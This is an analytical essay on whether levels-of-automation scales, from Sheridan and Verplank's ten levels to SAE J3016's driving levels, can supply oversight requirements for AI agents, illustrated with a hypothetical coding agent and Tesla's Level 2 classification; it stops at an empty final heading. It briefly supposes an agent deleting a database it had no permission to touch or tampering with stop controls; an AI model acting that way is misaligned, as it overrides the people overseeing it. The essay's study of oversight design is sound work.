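# Levels of automation as a basis for AI agent oversight requirements

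## What an oversight requirement has to say

A level of automation is a position on a scale that divides work between a person and a machine. At the bottom the person does everything, at the top the machine acts alone, and the levels between are different ways of sharing the work. Engineers used such scales for factory machinery in the 1950s and for undersea robots in the late 1970s, as Porter, Calinescu and colleagues recount in *INSYTE* (2025), their framework for classifying AI systems. Car makers, armed forces and, since about 2023, researchers working on AI agents have adopted the idea. Many of them want the level both to describe the machine and to determine whether the people around it must watch it, approve its actions, take over from it or leave it alone.

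An oversight requirement specifies who must oversee which actions, with what information, power, time limit and standard of performance. Whether a level of automation can supply such a requirement for an AI agent depends on how much the requirement has to contain, and everyday vocabulary leaves most of that unstated.

### Automation, autonomy and agents

Automation is the use of a machine to perform a function that a person performed or could perform. Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement, but definitions differ. Porter and colleagues define it as a system's capacity to accomplish objectives independently of human operational control, and they concede that engineers still don't agree on what the word means. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines it as a machine's ability to operate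 without human supervision. A machine that steers itself but needs someone to watch it has a lot of autonomy under Porter and colleagues' definition but little under Human Rights Watch's.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment system. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a synthesis of safety practice by an international group of researchers, lists perception, planning, memory and execution as agents' four capabilities. The OECD distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI", which it treats as the name of a wider socio-technical paradigm. General-purpose agents are the hardest to fit to a scale of automation levels. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can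 list every sequence of actions or every way of failing in advance.

The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes how independently an agent acts from what it can reach. A highly autonomous agent decides and executes on its own, while one with low autonomy pauses often for approval. The agent's "action space" is the set of tools, permissions and systems it can reach. An agent that never pauses but can only read one folder is more autonomous than one that asks for approval every few minutes and has the payroll password, but most employers would worry more about the second. There is a further distinction between what an agent is allowed to do and what it is able to do, since an agent may be able to delete a database that nobody gave it permission to touch.

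Human oversight, in the wide sense, means that a person monitors, approves, corrects or stops a system's actions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define it as supervision by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence the system's operations or effects. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that it has to be deliberate, so somebody must assign the job and train the person for it. A company can't count a colleague happening to notice a mistake as oversight, even if it is useful. In their account, oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe.

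### In, on and out of the loop

Most people describe oversight in terms of "the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch drew the now familiar three-way distinction for weapons, which generalises easily to other systems. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person before it acts. A system with a human on the loop acts unless a person who is watching intervenes. A system with a human out of the loop acts with nobody in a position to intervene in time.

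*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes more precisely between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A human is in the loop if the process produces no output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process can run alone but the person can redirect it. One way to tell which applies is to ask whether work would continue if the person went home early.

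This is a good distinction, but not everyone uses the words this way. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves "human-in-the-loop" for arrangements in which the AI drives decisions and people step in only for exceptions and high-risk cases. By Baum and Laux's definition, most decisions in such a system have no human in the loop. Mitchell and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. They say its meanings vary because it came into AI from aviation, from autonomous weapons and from machine learning, where the human was often an annotator.

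Even with an agreed definition, whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on which process one picks out. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses the example of adaptive cruise control. A driver who sets the control and steers is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Baum and Laux accept the point and describe a car that needs confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route subject to override, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The person has a different role in each function, so a single label for the whole car would fit only one of the three.

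### A coding agent and its human

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that can read and edit files, run tests, message staff and release software to customers. The company's policy describes the arrangement only as having "a human in the loop". A new engineer given that role would have to find out what it involves before doing it.

An oversight requirement first has to specify who the human overseer is. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system and found a risk that neither of two formally designated overseers would take responsibility. Laws can be precise about who oversees a system. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires two competent, trained people with the necessary authority to separately confirm certain identifications of a person by an AI system, with exceptions for fields such as policing and border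 control.

An oversight requirement also has to specify which actions need approval. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends approval gates for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or out of the ordinary. That is sensible, but someone still has to turn it into a list, which is hard to do for the coding agent. Releasing software clearly belongs on the list, but editing a file usually doesn't, unless the file controls who can log in. The *Singapore Consensus* also quotes OpenAI's warning that incidents may come "from the specific order and combination of tool calls", in which case no single step would have seemed to need approval.

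The overseer then needs information and power, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. The person must know that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it, and must be able to take that action. They exclude "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that doesn't work. For agents, Singapore AISI divides the power into pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing, none of which the agent should be able to tamper with. Reversing is easy to forget, but stopping the coding agent does nothing about the faulty version that customers installed an hour ago.

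Speed matters most when the person's role is to stop a system that otherwise acts on its own, because intervening after the harm is too late. It also matters when the system needs a person's approval before acting. DiNapoli gives the example of C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator formally has to certify the target, but a former operator described the time available as close to the limit of human reaction time.

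Finally, an oversight requirement has to specify reliability, meaning the share of problems the overseer must catch. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system but gives no figure. Baum and Laux think a threshold is hard to set because there is no ground truth for "safe enough". But a company can decide what rate it will accept from its own reviewers without settling what the ideal threshold is.

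The following table shows two invented versions of the company's arrangement.

| What the rule must fix | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | A release engineer with no stake in the task | The developer who gave the agent the task |
| Which actions | Every release and every deletion | The start of each working session |
| Information | The changed lines of code and the test results | The agent's one-sentence plan |
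| Power | Refuse, send back, stop the agent, withdraw a release | Approve, or close the window |
| Speed | The agent waits as long as the review takes | The developer has a minute before the next task |
| Reliability | Finds nine in ten faults that colleagues plant as a check | Nobody has measured it |

Both versions have a human in the loop but little else in common. Version B has one even in Baum and Laux's strict sense, since no session starts without the click. Version B is also plausible. Mitchell and colleagues note that users of coding agents commonly act as their own overseers, approving one prompt after another while trying to get their work done.

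### What a term rules out

A policy term constrains deployments only if some deployment would observably violate it. Readers can test any phrase in a policy by asking for an example of a company breaking it and the evidence that would show the breach.

"A human in the loop" is a weak requirement unless someone narrows it. DiNapoli complains that the phrase has no qualitative threshold, so a person who presses the "fire" button whenever a red light comes on counts as much as one who understands the situation. He borrows a list of nine roles that humans play in automated decisions from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. All nine satisfy the phrase, including correcting errors, taking the blame, and being a "warm body" whose job the rule preserves. The broadest reading comes from an argument he cites from James Baker's *The Centaur's Dilemma*, that a human is always in the loop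 because a human wrote the initial code and chose to deploy the machine. Under that reading, the coding agent would comply with the policy whatever it did.

The phrase can be made specific enough to check. If the company says that it means a gate, and that the process is releasing software to customers, then a release with no approval on record is a violation that anyone with access to the logs can find. This version establishes which actions need a person and gives that person the power to withhold a release. It doesn't specify who the approver is, what information they receive, how much time they have, or how good their review must be.

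The word "observable" also excludes requirements that depend on what an overseer is aware of. Article 14 expects a system's provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, doubt that anyone has a clear standard for when a person is aware in this sense. An auditor can check that the person received a warning, but any company that sent one would pass. Or the auditor can watch overseers at work and count the bad outputs they catch, but this costs far more and the results may not apply to other workplaces. Without concrete standards, they argue, virtually any implementation could pass as compliant, particularly when a company justifies its arrangement afterward.

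A term can pass this test without being precise. It fails only when nobody can describe what would breach it, and courts find people in breach of "reasonable care" even though the phrase is vague. A requirement can therefore leave room for judgment. Oversight depends on context, as Langer and colleagues stress, so such a requirement may suit a hospital and a bank better than a fixed number would. A rule can also pass the test and still be a bad rule. For example, requiring all approvers to sit in the Dublin office would constrain a company without protecting anyone.

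### Describing, designing and imposing a duty

A taxonomy of automation can describe a system, guide its design, or impose a duty on someone, and one meant only for the first two uses should not be faulted for imposing no duty. Porter and colleagues credit levels with helping people compare systems, plan development and discuss how to divide work between human and machine. They criticize a single overall level as too coarse a description of agents, because it combines things that vary separately. They replace it with eight dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5, of which only two concern independence from human control. These dimensions still only describe an agent, so an engineer could not determine from its scores on all eight whether to read the code.

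Problems usually start when a description of the human's position is used as a requirement. Baum and Laux give the example of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Many read it as demanding a human in the decision chain, but a person who approves everything unread would meet that demand. Baum and Laux argue that holding the right position is typically necessary for oversight but never sufficient, because the person also needs preparation, information and authority. They also argue that someone who must click "approve" is, in that role, part of the process and not overseeing it. This is stricter than common usage, which counts approval as oversight. Under either usage, their practical point holds that a rule about where the person sits in the process can't replace a rule about how well they oversee it.

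Conversely, a rule such as "Two engineers must sign every release" imposes a clear duty but is useless for comparing one agent with another.

### From a level to a requirement

Basing an oversight duty on a level of automation takes several steps. The first is to define the levels, which people have done since the 1970s, using scales of up to ten levels. The second is to decide which level the system has. This is already difficult for the coding agent, which edits files without asking but asks before releasing code, and a change of settings next month may reverse that. The third is to derive a person's role from the level, such as approver, monitor, or driver ready to take over. The fourth is to check that a person can perform that role for a full working day, which decades of research on automation give reason to doubt.

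The fifth step is to keep the claim true as the system changes. The company may swap in a more capable model, connect the agent to the billing system, or run twenty agents where it ran one, and its policy will still say "a human in the loop". Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wants organisations to adapt the human in the loop for agents, and advises them to audit that oversight regularly to check that it remains effective.

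## Human factors scales: ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people on the surface control vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed, and how that control changes as a computer does more of the work. Sheridan and Verplank worked in human factors, the branch of engineering that studies how people work with machines. Divers were already near the greatest depths the human body can stand, and nobody could yet build a robot to do varied jobs on the seabed by itself, so the practical course was to give operators a modest computer and leave the planning to them.

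Their laboratory at MIT was building an arm that an operator could teach to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it and pulled. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on, and the arm repeated the steps. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop. This was a small job with an obvious end, and the ten levels make most sense with a job of that size in mind.

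### Ten levels, in two versions

Sheridan and Verplank's table ranks ten ways of sharing one elementary decision between a person and a computer. Most people know it from the shorter version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below paraphrases both.

| Level | 1978 version | Short version, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
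| 1 | The human does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer works out options and suggests one, which the human can ignore | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not do | The computer suggests one option |
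| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human with plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the human a restricted time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and has to tell the human what it did | The computer acts, then has to tell the human |
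| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked | The computer tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human | The computer decides whether to tell the human |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human | The computer decides everything and ignores the human |

Sheridan is an author of both papers, so the differences are not the result of someone else miscopying the scale. For oversight, the worst loss is at level 6, where "plenty of time" became "restricted time". "Plenty of time" is vague, but it rules out giving the operator only two seconds, which "restricted time" allows.

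The top level also changed, from the computer deciding whether the job should be done, in the 1978 list, to the computer ignoring people while doing it, in the short list. These are different kinds of independence. A coding agent that works all night on an assigned bug may ignore everyone, but it didn't choose the bug. If it decides for itself that the billing system needs rewriting, it is also choosing the job, which the short list doesn't treat separately.

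At the lowest level of the 1978 scale, a computer still carries out the human's decision, whereas in the short list the human has no help at all. Both readings still appear. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels in its text as Sheridan and Verplank did, but reprints the short list in its table. The original levels differed mainly in who decides, with the machine doing the physical work throughout. The short list's lowest level also depends on who acts, so its single scale covers both deciding and acting.

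Finally, the short list doesn't mention that a level applies to a single decision. The 1978 table broke each level down into who asks for options, who selects, who approves, who starts the action and who reports on it. Without that detail, people can easily give a whole system one number, which often doesn't fit even modest software. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) used the ten levels to classify tools that help people explore data through charts. It found only five of the ten in use. At the highest of these, the system acts and then informs the human. The review also describes a tool that works at different levels in different modules.

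### Dividing the task

Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divides control of a changing situation into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The human, the computer or both can perform each function, which allows 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The taxonomy includes ten of these, from "manual control" to "full automation".

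In "batch processing", one of the ten levels, the person thinks of the options and picks one, and the computer carries it out. This is close to Sheridan and Verplank's level 1. In "supervisory control", another of the ten, the computer generates the options, selects one and carries it out, while the person watches and can step in.

In the middle of the list, moving from level 6 to level 7 gives the person a larger role in selecting but limits the options. At level 6, "blended decision making", the person and the computer both generate options and share the selection. At level 7, "rigid system", the computer generates a limited set of options and the person alone selects from it, without being able to add others. Anyone writing a rule that requires "more oversight above level 6" would first have to decide which of these two changes the oversight is meant to make up for.

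Endsley and Kaber compared the levels experimentally and found that people and computers generating options together did worse than either alone. A designer could not infer this from a ranking of the levels by overall independence.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens took the division further by letting each part of the task have its own level of automation. Their four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the first stage, a machine that points a sensor where the operator directs has a low level of automation, and one that filters what the operator sees has a high level. At the second, a simple aid might extend a trend line forward, while a more advanced one combines many readings into a single assessment. The ten-level list applies mainly to the third stage, choosing an action. Their example for the fourth is the photocopier, which can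 leave the sorting and stapling to the user or do them itself.

The result is a profile of four levels. Engineers later wanted numbers for every function, and Porter and colleagues report that SESAR, the European air traffic management programme, assigned numbered levels to all four.

### How the 2000 model chooses a level

Designers were meant to set the profile by following a procedure, shown in the 2000 paper as a flow chart with a loop. They start with a particular function, ask which stages a machine could take on, and pick a provisional level for each.

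In the paper's method, the designer then examines how that choice affects people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency (failing to check a machine that usually works) and loss of skill. If the provisional level does badly on these, the designer tries another.

A level that is still acceptable is then judged on how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong action would do. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high automation of the first two stages if the machine was reliable. They were more cautious about letting it choose an action. The machine can decide when mistakes would do little harm, but it should usually only make suggestions when the harm would be serious. They made an exception for when a person has no time to respond, such as when a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls itself up because the pilot has done nothing.

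This is a sensible way to design a cockpit, but it requires the designer to know in advance what the function is, how often the machine gets it wrong and how serious an error would be. For a general-purpose agent, all of these vary from one user request to the next.

### Scoring the coding agent

Suppose the company's coding agent must fix a fault a customer reported. Edits and releases need separate columns because only releases wait for approval.

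| Stage | Editing a file | Releasing the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the agent picks which files and error reports to read | High: the agent gathers the changed lines and test results |
| Analysing it | High: the agent works out the cause | High: the agent judges whether the tests are good enough |
| Choosing an action | Level 7: the agent makes the edit, then lists it | Level 5: the agent proposes a release and waits for approval |
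| Carrying it out | High | High |

"High" is a judgment here, since the 2000 paper numbers levels only for the decision stage. Even so, the profile is more informative than a single number for the agent. It shows that the company treats releases differently from edits. It also shows that the person who approves a release depends on the agent for the information used to judge it, which is not clear from the phrase "human in the loop".

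An oversight requirement has six items to fix, and the profile covers them unevenly.

| Item | What the profile supplies |
|---|---|
| Who oversees | Nothing |
| Which actions | Every release, once somebody has separated releases from edits |
| Information | A warning that the agent selects and interprets the evidence, but no list of what the person must see |
| Power | Refusing a release, but nothing about stopping the agent or withdrawing a release |
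| Speed | The agent waits at a release, so the person needs no deadline there. Nothing on how fast someone must catch a bad edit |
| Reliability | Nothing |

Only the list of actions is nearly complete, and the company supplied that itself when it drew the columns. The blanks matter because almost every score would stay the same if releases were approved not by the release engineer but by the developer who set the task and wants to go home. If the developer also read the agent's one-sentence summary instead of the changed lines, one could argue for a higher score at the analysis stage, but the release would still be at level 5.

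The design procedure would be more useful than the profile. To check for complacency, the company might plant ten faults in trial releases and find that its reviewers catch four. It could then repeat the trial with reviewers reading the changed lines before they see the agent's summary. A record of that trial would show who reviewed, what they saw, how long they took and how many faults they found. Most of what the requirement was missing would be in that record, and a policy that specifies only "level 5" leaves all of it out.

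The stages also fit the agent less neatly than they appear to in the table. Running a test gathers information, but it is also an action, and a badly written test can overwrite a live database. Choosing which file to open next is a decision. The agent may go through all four stages hundreds of times in one task, each time at a slightly different level. Parasuraman and colleagues admitted that their stages were a gross simplification of how people think and that the stages overlap in real tasks. The simplification matters little for a single well-understood function. For the agent, someone has to choose which of the hundreds of rounds to score, and the model doesn't specify how.

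### What the scales are for

Human factors researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether levels of automation are useful, and much of the argument depends on what people expect the levels to do.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to the idea of dividing work between people and machines. The title refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Such lists assume that a machine can take over a function without changing the rest of the job, which Dekker and Woods called the substitution myth. In their view, new automation changes the work by creating tasks and errors that nobody had before. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines would get along.

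The coding agent supports Dekker and Woods's argument. Someone reviewing its code has to work out why each line is there, which a developer who wrote the code would already know. This is a new job, and sometimes a harder one than writing the code. But Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also wrote that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it, which is why their procedure has designers examine the effect on people before settling on a level. Dekker and Woods's objection therefore applies most strongly to anyone who infers the human's role from the scale alone, assuming that because the human approves at level 5, somebody competent is checking. It applies less to a designer who runs the trials, although such a designer could still miss an effect that isn't on the paper's list.

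Another criticism is that a single scale can't represent autonomy. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Johnson drew on a 2012 US defence review that also criticised levels. They distinguished a machine's ability to look after itself from its freedom from outside control, which is close to the difference between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. Simmler and Frischknecht's *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (2020) puts automation and autonomy on separate axes with five levels each. Automation is how much of the task the machine does, and autonomy is how independently it does it. Two fully self-driving cars can therefore differ in autonomy if one always responds to the same input in the same way and the other learns and exchanges data with other machines.

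Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the ten-level list "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one means less of the other. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both. The coding agent can have both if it edits freely in a separate copy of the code, where the developer can inspect every change and undo any of them with one command. The agent is at level 7 for each edit, which looks like weak human control, yet the developer has more control than someone who must approve each edit in the live system and can't undo it. The scale records who decides on an action but not whether anyone can reverse the result.

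These objections rule out using a single number for a whole agent. They are weaker against the four-stage model, which gives each stage its own level, but those four levels still don't record whether the agent's actions are reversible or what permissions it has.

The dispute peaked in 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a critique by David Kaber, co-author of the 1999 taxonomy, with replies from colleagues. Experiments on levels had given conflicting results, and Kaber argued that describing a level was of little use to designers unless the description could be connected to how people perform. He wanted to repair the frameworks. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, again calls for descriptive accounts of how people respond to each level, and cites the levels of driving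 automation as an example of a taxonomy that needs more detail.

Jamieson and Skraaning, two of those who replied, thought the repair was hopeless. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they found little evidence that levels predict performance in complex work such as running a nuclear plant, and doubted that finer levels would predict it any better. They blamed the failure on faulty concepts and noted that 65 years had passed without data to support the predictions.

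Jamieson and Skraaning's examples from industry matter more for oversight, because they concern people trying to work by levels. Several airlines had written policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy. After some experience, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, since pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different ways. They rewrote their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop is weak evidence, but the airlines gave up on the levels even though they had a commercial reason to make their policies work.

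They add that research on levels did not help with questions that came up while they were designing controls for highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether the crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents the rest, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. A company that runs twenty coding agents has to answer the same questions before it can say who oversees what.

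Defenders of levels mostly made weaker claims than the ones critics attacked. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) presents stages and levels as a model of a trade-off, in which more automation helps while things go well and hurts when the machine fails. Designers can benefit from that warning without exact predictions. Wickens also argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. In her reply, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018), Mica Endsley defends the level as one of the choices that any designer has to make. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she presents the choice as a grid, with functions such as guidance and targeting down one side and levels from fully manual to full autonomy along the other. The level for a given task can shift over time as needed.

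Endsley's defence seems right for design, but it gives a regulator no reason to treat the level as a duty. Somebody has to decide whether the coding agent will suggest a release, propose one for approval or release without asking, and a list of the possibilities reduces the chance of overlooking one. The grid also handles the airlines' problem, since each feature can have its own level, but it gives up the stable label that a rule-writer wanted. If the agent's level differs by function and changes during the afternoon, a duty attached to "level 5 agents" has no fixed set of agents to apply to.

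*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), which concerns systems that combine people, software and physical machinery, defines each level by the set of actions available to the automation. This definition would give a regulator a firmer standard, because a level can rule out specific actions. If the coding agent's level allows only reading, editing and testing, then any release by the agent is a breach.

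The drawback is that levels defined this way can't always be ranked from lowest to highest. If one agent may edit but not release, and another may release but not edit, neither is at a higher level, because neither agent's set of allowed actions contains the other's. With ten actions to allow or forbid, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, but a scale on which each level adds actions to the one below can include at most eleven of them.

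## Driving automation levels and the duties of the driver

The best argument for levels comes from cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, lorry and aerospace industries, first issued the document in 2014. Car makers and regulators routinely use its numbered levels, and some proposals for AI agents borrow them. Unlike the human factors scales, J3016 defines the role of the person in the car at every level.

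The April 2021 edition is still current. ISO publishes a technically equivalent document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is under review. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned successor under the same title, begun in August 2023.

### Four questions

J3016 covers only the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, including steering, braking, looking out for hazards, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to leave. SAE also excludes systems that intervene only for a moment, so a car whose only automation is emergency braking is at Level 0. A car with old-fashioned cruise control is also at Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic.

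A more capable system is at Level 1 if it either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 or above if it does both.

The SAE levels also depend on who watches the road and reacts to what is there. A Level 2 system does part of this, but the driver has to handle the events it can't recognise or respond to. A system that does all of it is at Level 3 or above.

The next question is who takes over when something fails or when the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. That person or system must either keep driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder. A Level 3 system sometimes needs a person to do this, while a Level 4 or 5 system can always reach a stable stop by itself.

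Levels 4 and 5 differ in their operating domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as motorways in fair weather, or a military base in daylight at up to 25 mph. A Level 4 system has a limited domain, while a Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Operating domain | Duty of the person while the system is on |
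|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Do all the driving |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited | Do the rest of the driving, supervise the system and step in immediately when needed |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | Watch the road, supervise the system and step in immediately when needed |
| 3 | System | System | Person | Limited | Stay fit to drive, and take over on request or after an obvious fault |
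| 4 | System | System | System | Limited | None |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited | None |

The six levels give someone in the car one of three roles: driver at Levels 0 to 2, "fallback-ready user" at Level 3, and passenger at Levels 4 and 5. SAE lists the driver's duties at Levels 1 and 2 in identical words. Only two boundaries therefore matter for oversight, the one between Levels 2 and 3, where the person may stop watching, and the one between Levels 3 and 4, where the person may stop being ready to take over.

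At Level 3, the person doesn't have to watch the road but has to be "receptive", which SAE compares to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. If a front tyre bursts, the person should feel the car pull to one side and take over, even if the system has issued no request, but they aren't expected to notice if the glass falls out of a wing mirror.

At Level 4 the person no longer has a duty to take over from the system, but also can't always take control immediately. A Level 3 system must hand back control as soon as the person asks, whereas a Level 4 system may delay, for example while it is in a tight bend or in a convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage safely.

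### Why these levels constrain more than a general scale

DiNapoli's example of adaptive cruise control showed that whether someone is in the loop or on the loop depends on which process is being considered. J3016 avoids this problem by specifying in advance that the process is driving. A person using adaptive cruise control is therefore the driver, and has to monitor both the road and the gap to the car ahead.

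Levels also apply to individual features rather than to the whole car. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The person's role at any moment depends on which of these is switched on. Assigning levels by feature avoids most of the problems caused by giving a single label to a machine with several functions.

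A level alone does not fully describe a system, so SAE International requires the operating domain alongside it for Levels 1 through 4. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that handles mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE therefore treats the numbers as names, not ranks, and rules out fractions such as 2.5. At Levels 3 and 4, the system itself must also prevent operation outside its domain.

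Some claims about levels can therefore be shown to be false. Suppose a taxi company describes its cars as Level 4, but a remote worker sometimes has to take over when a car gets into difficulty. By SAE's definitions, the cars are Level 3. If the remote worker only looks through the cameras and tells a stopped car that the object ahead is an empty bag, the cars can still be Level 4, because they do all the driving. An investigator with the company's logs could tell which happened. It is hard to think of a similar check for a claim that a system has "a human in the loop".

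Level 3 also covers most of the items on the list of what an oversight requirement must specify. The overseer is a qualified person, normally the one in the driver's seat, who must take over the driving when the system requests it or when there is a fault that anyone would feel. That person has the power to take control immediately. SAE is less precise about how quickly they must respond. It says the system must keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a request, which might mean three seconds or ten. It also gives no figure for how often people must take over successfully. Even so, Level 3 specifies much more than the company in the earlier example did by scoring its coding agent's releases at level 5 on the ten-level scale.

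### What a level leaves open

SAE describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". J3016 is voluntary and imposes no requirements. Falling short of the definition of Level 4 doesn't by itself make a system unsafe or non-compliant. Legislators can base duties on the definitions, and SAE had that use in mind, but the force of those duties comes from the legislation.

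The manufacturer chooses a driving automation system's level. SAE accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level, so the level is based on what the manufacturer designed the system to do. A system designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even if it encounters a road it can't handle. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still its fallback-ready user, although SAE's definition of that role requires the person to be receptive.

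The automation level depends on the role that the system's design assigns to the driver, so it stays the same even if a driver who is supposed to be supervising falls asleep. If the level depended on behaviour, a driver could change it by picking up a phone, and no manufacturer could state a level in advance. Defining roles by design also makes it possible to identify neglect, because the sleeping driver had a job and wasn't doing it. The drawback is that the level doesn't show whether anyone is doing the job, or whether an ordinary person could.

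### Tesla and the duty to watch

A driving system's automation level can depend heavily on the manufacturer's choice. The system Tesla has sold in the United States as Full Self-Driving can steer, change lanes, turn at junctions and stop at traffic lights, but Tesla classifies it as Level 2. In letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020, Tesla said that the version for city streets could not recognise or respond to some events, and that it expected the final release to remain at Level 2.

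Tesla's argument that its system is at Level 2 is defensible under J3016's definitions, because a system that leaves part of the watching to the driver is at Level 2 however many manoeuvres it can perform. The classification also suits Tesla, because it makes the owner the driver at all times, with a duty to catch whatever the system misses, and because California's permit rules for testing autonomous vehicles start at Level 3 and so did not apply.

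Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, think the classification is wrong. They argue that the level should follow the design intent, and that Tesla has made its intent clear by promising cars that drive themselves. J3016 gives them some support. Under its rule on test vehicles, a system meant for Level 4 doesn't become Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it. In their view, Tesla's customers were acting as test drivers for an unfinished automated system, without the training and controls that testing normally involves.

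J3016 doesn't settle this, because its rule refers to the intent for the production system, and the two sides disagree about whether that means the product now on sale or the one Tesla hopes to sell eventually. Koopman and Widen have the stronger case on regulation, because a state that wants to control the testing of automated cars has little reason to exempt a company that lets its customers do the testing. But owners should be told that the system is Level 2, because a label that suggested watching was optional would put them in danger. The same number is used to warn the driver and to inform the regulator about what is under development, and here those purposes conflict.

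The classification also did not ensure that drivers watched. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States because the controls on Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla added more alerts and checks through a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, closed its investigation in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. Autosteer remained at Level 2 after the recall. SAE mentions monitoring the user as a way to counter over-reliance, mainly at Levels 2 and 3, but a system can be classified at the same level with or without it.

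The name probably didn't help. SAE advises against the term "self-driving", partly because people misapply it to Levels 1 and 2. Tesla has now renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe (Salisbury, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*). The new name describes a Level 2 system better. The renaming also shows that a product's name can change while its level stays the same. A company that assigns its own level can also leave it unchanged when the product itself changes.

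### The British alternative

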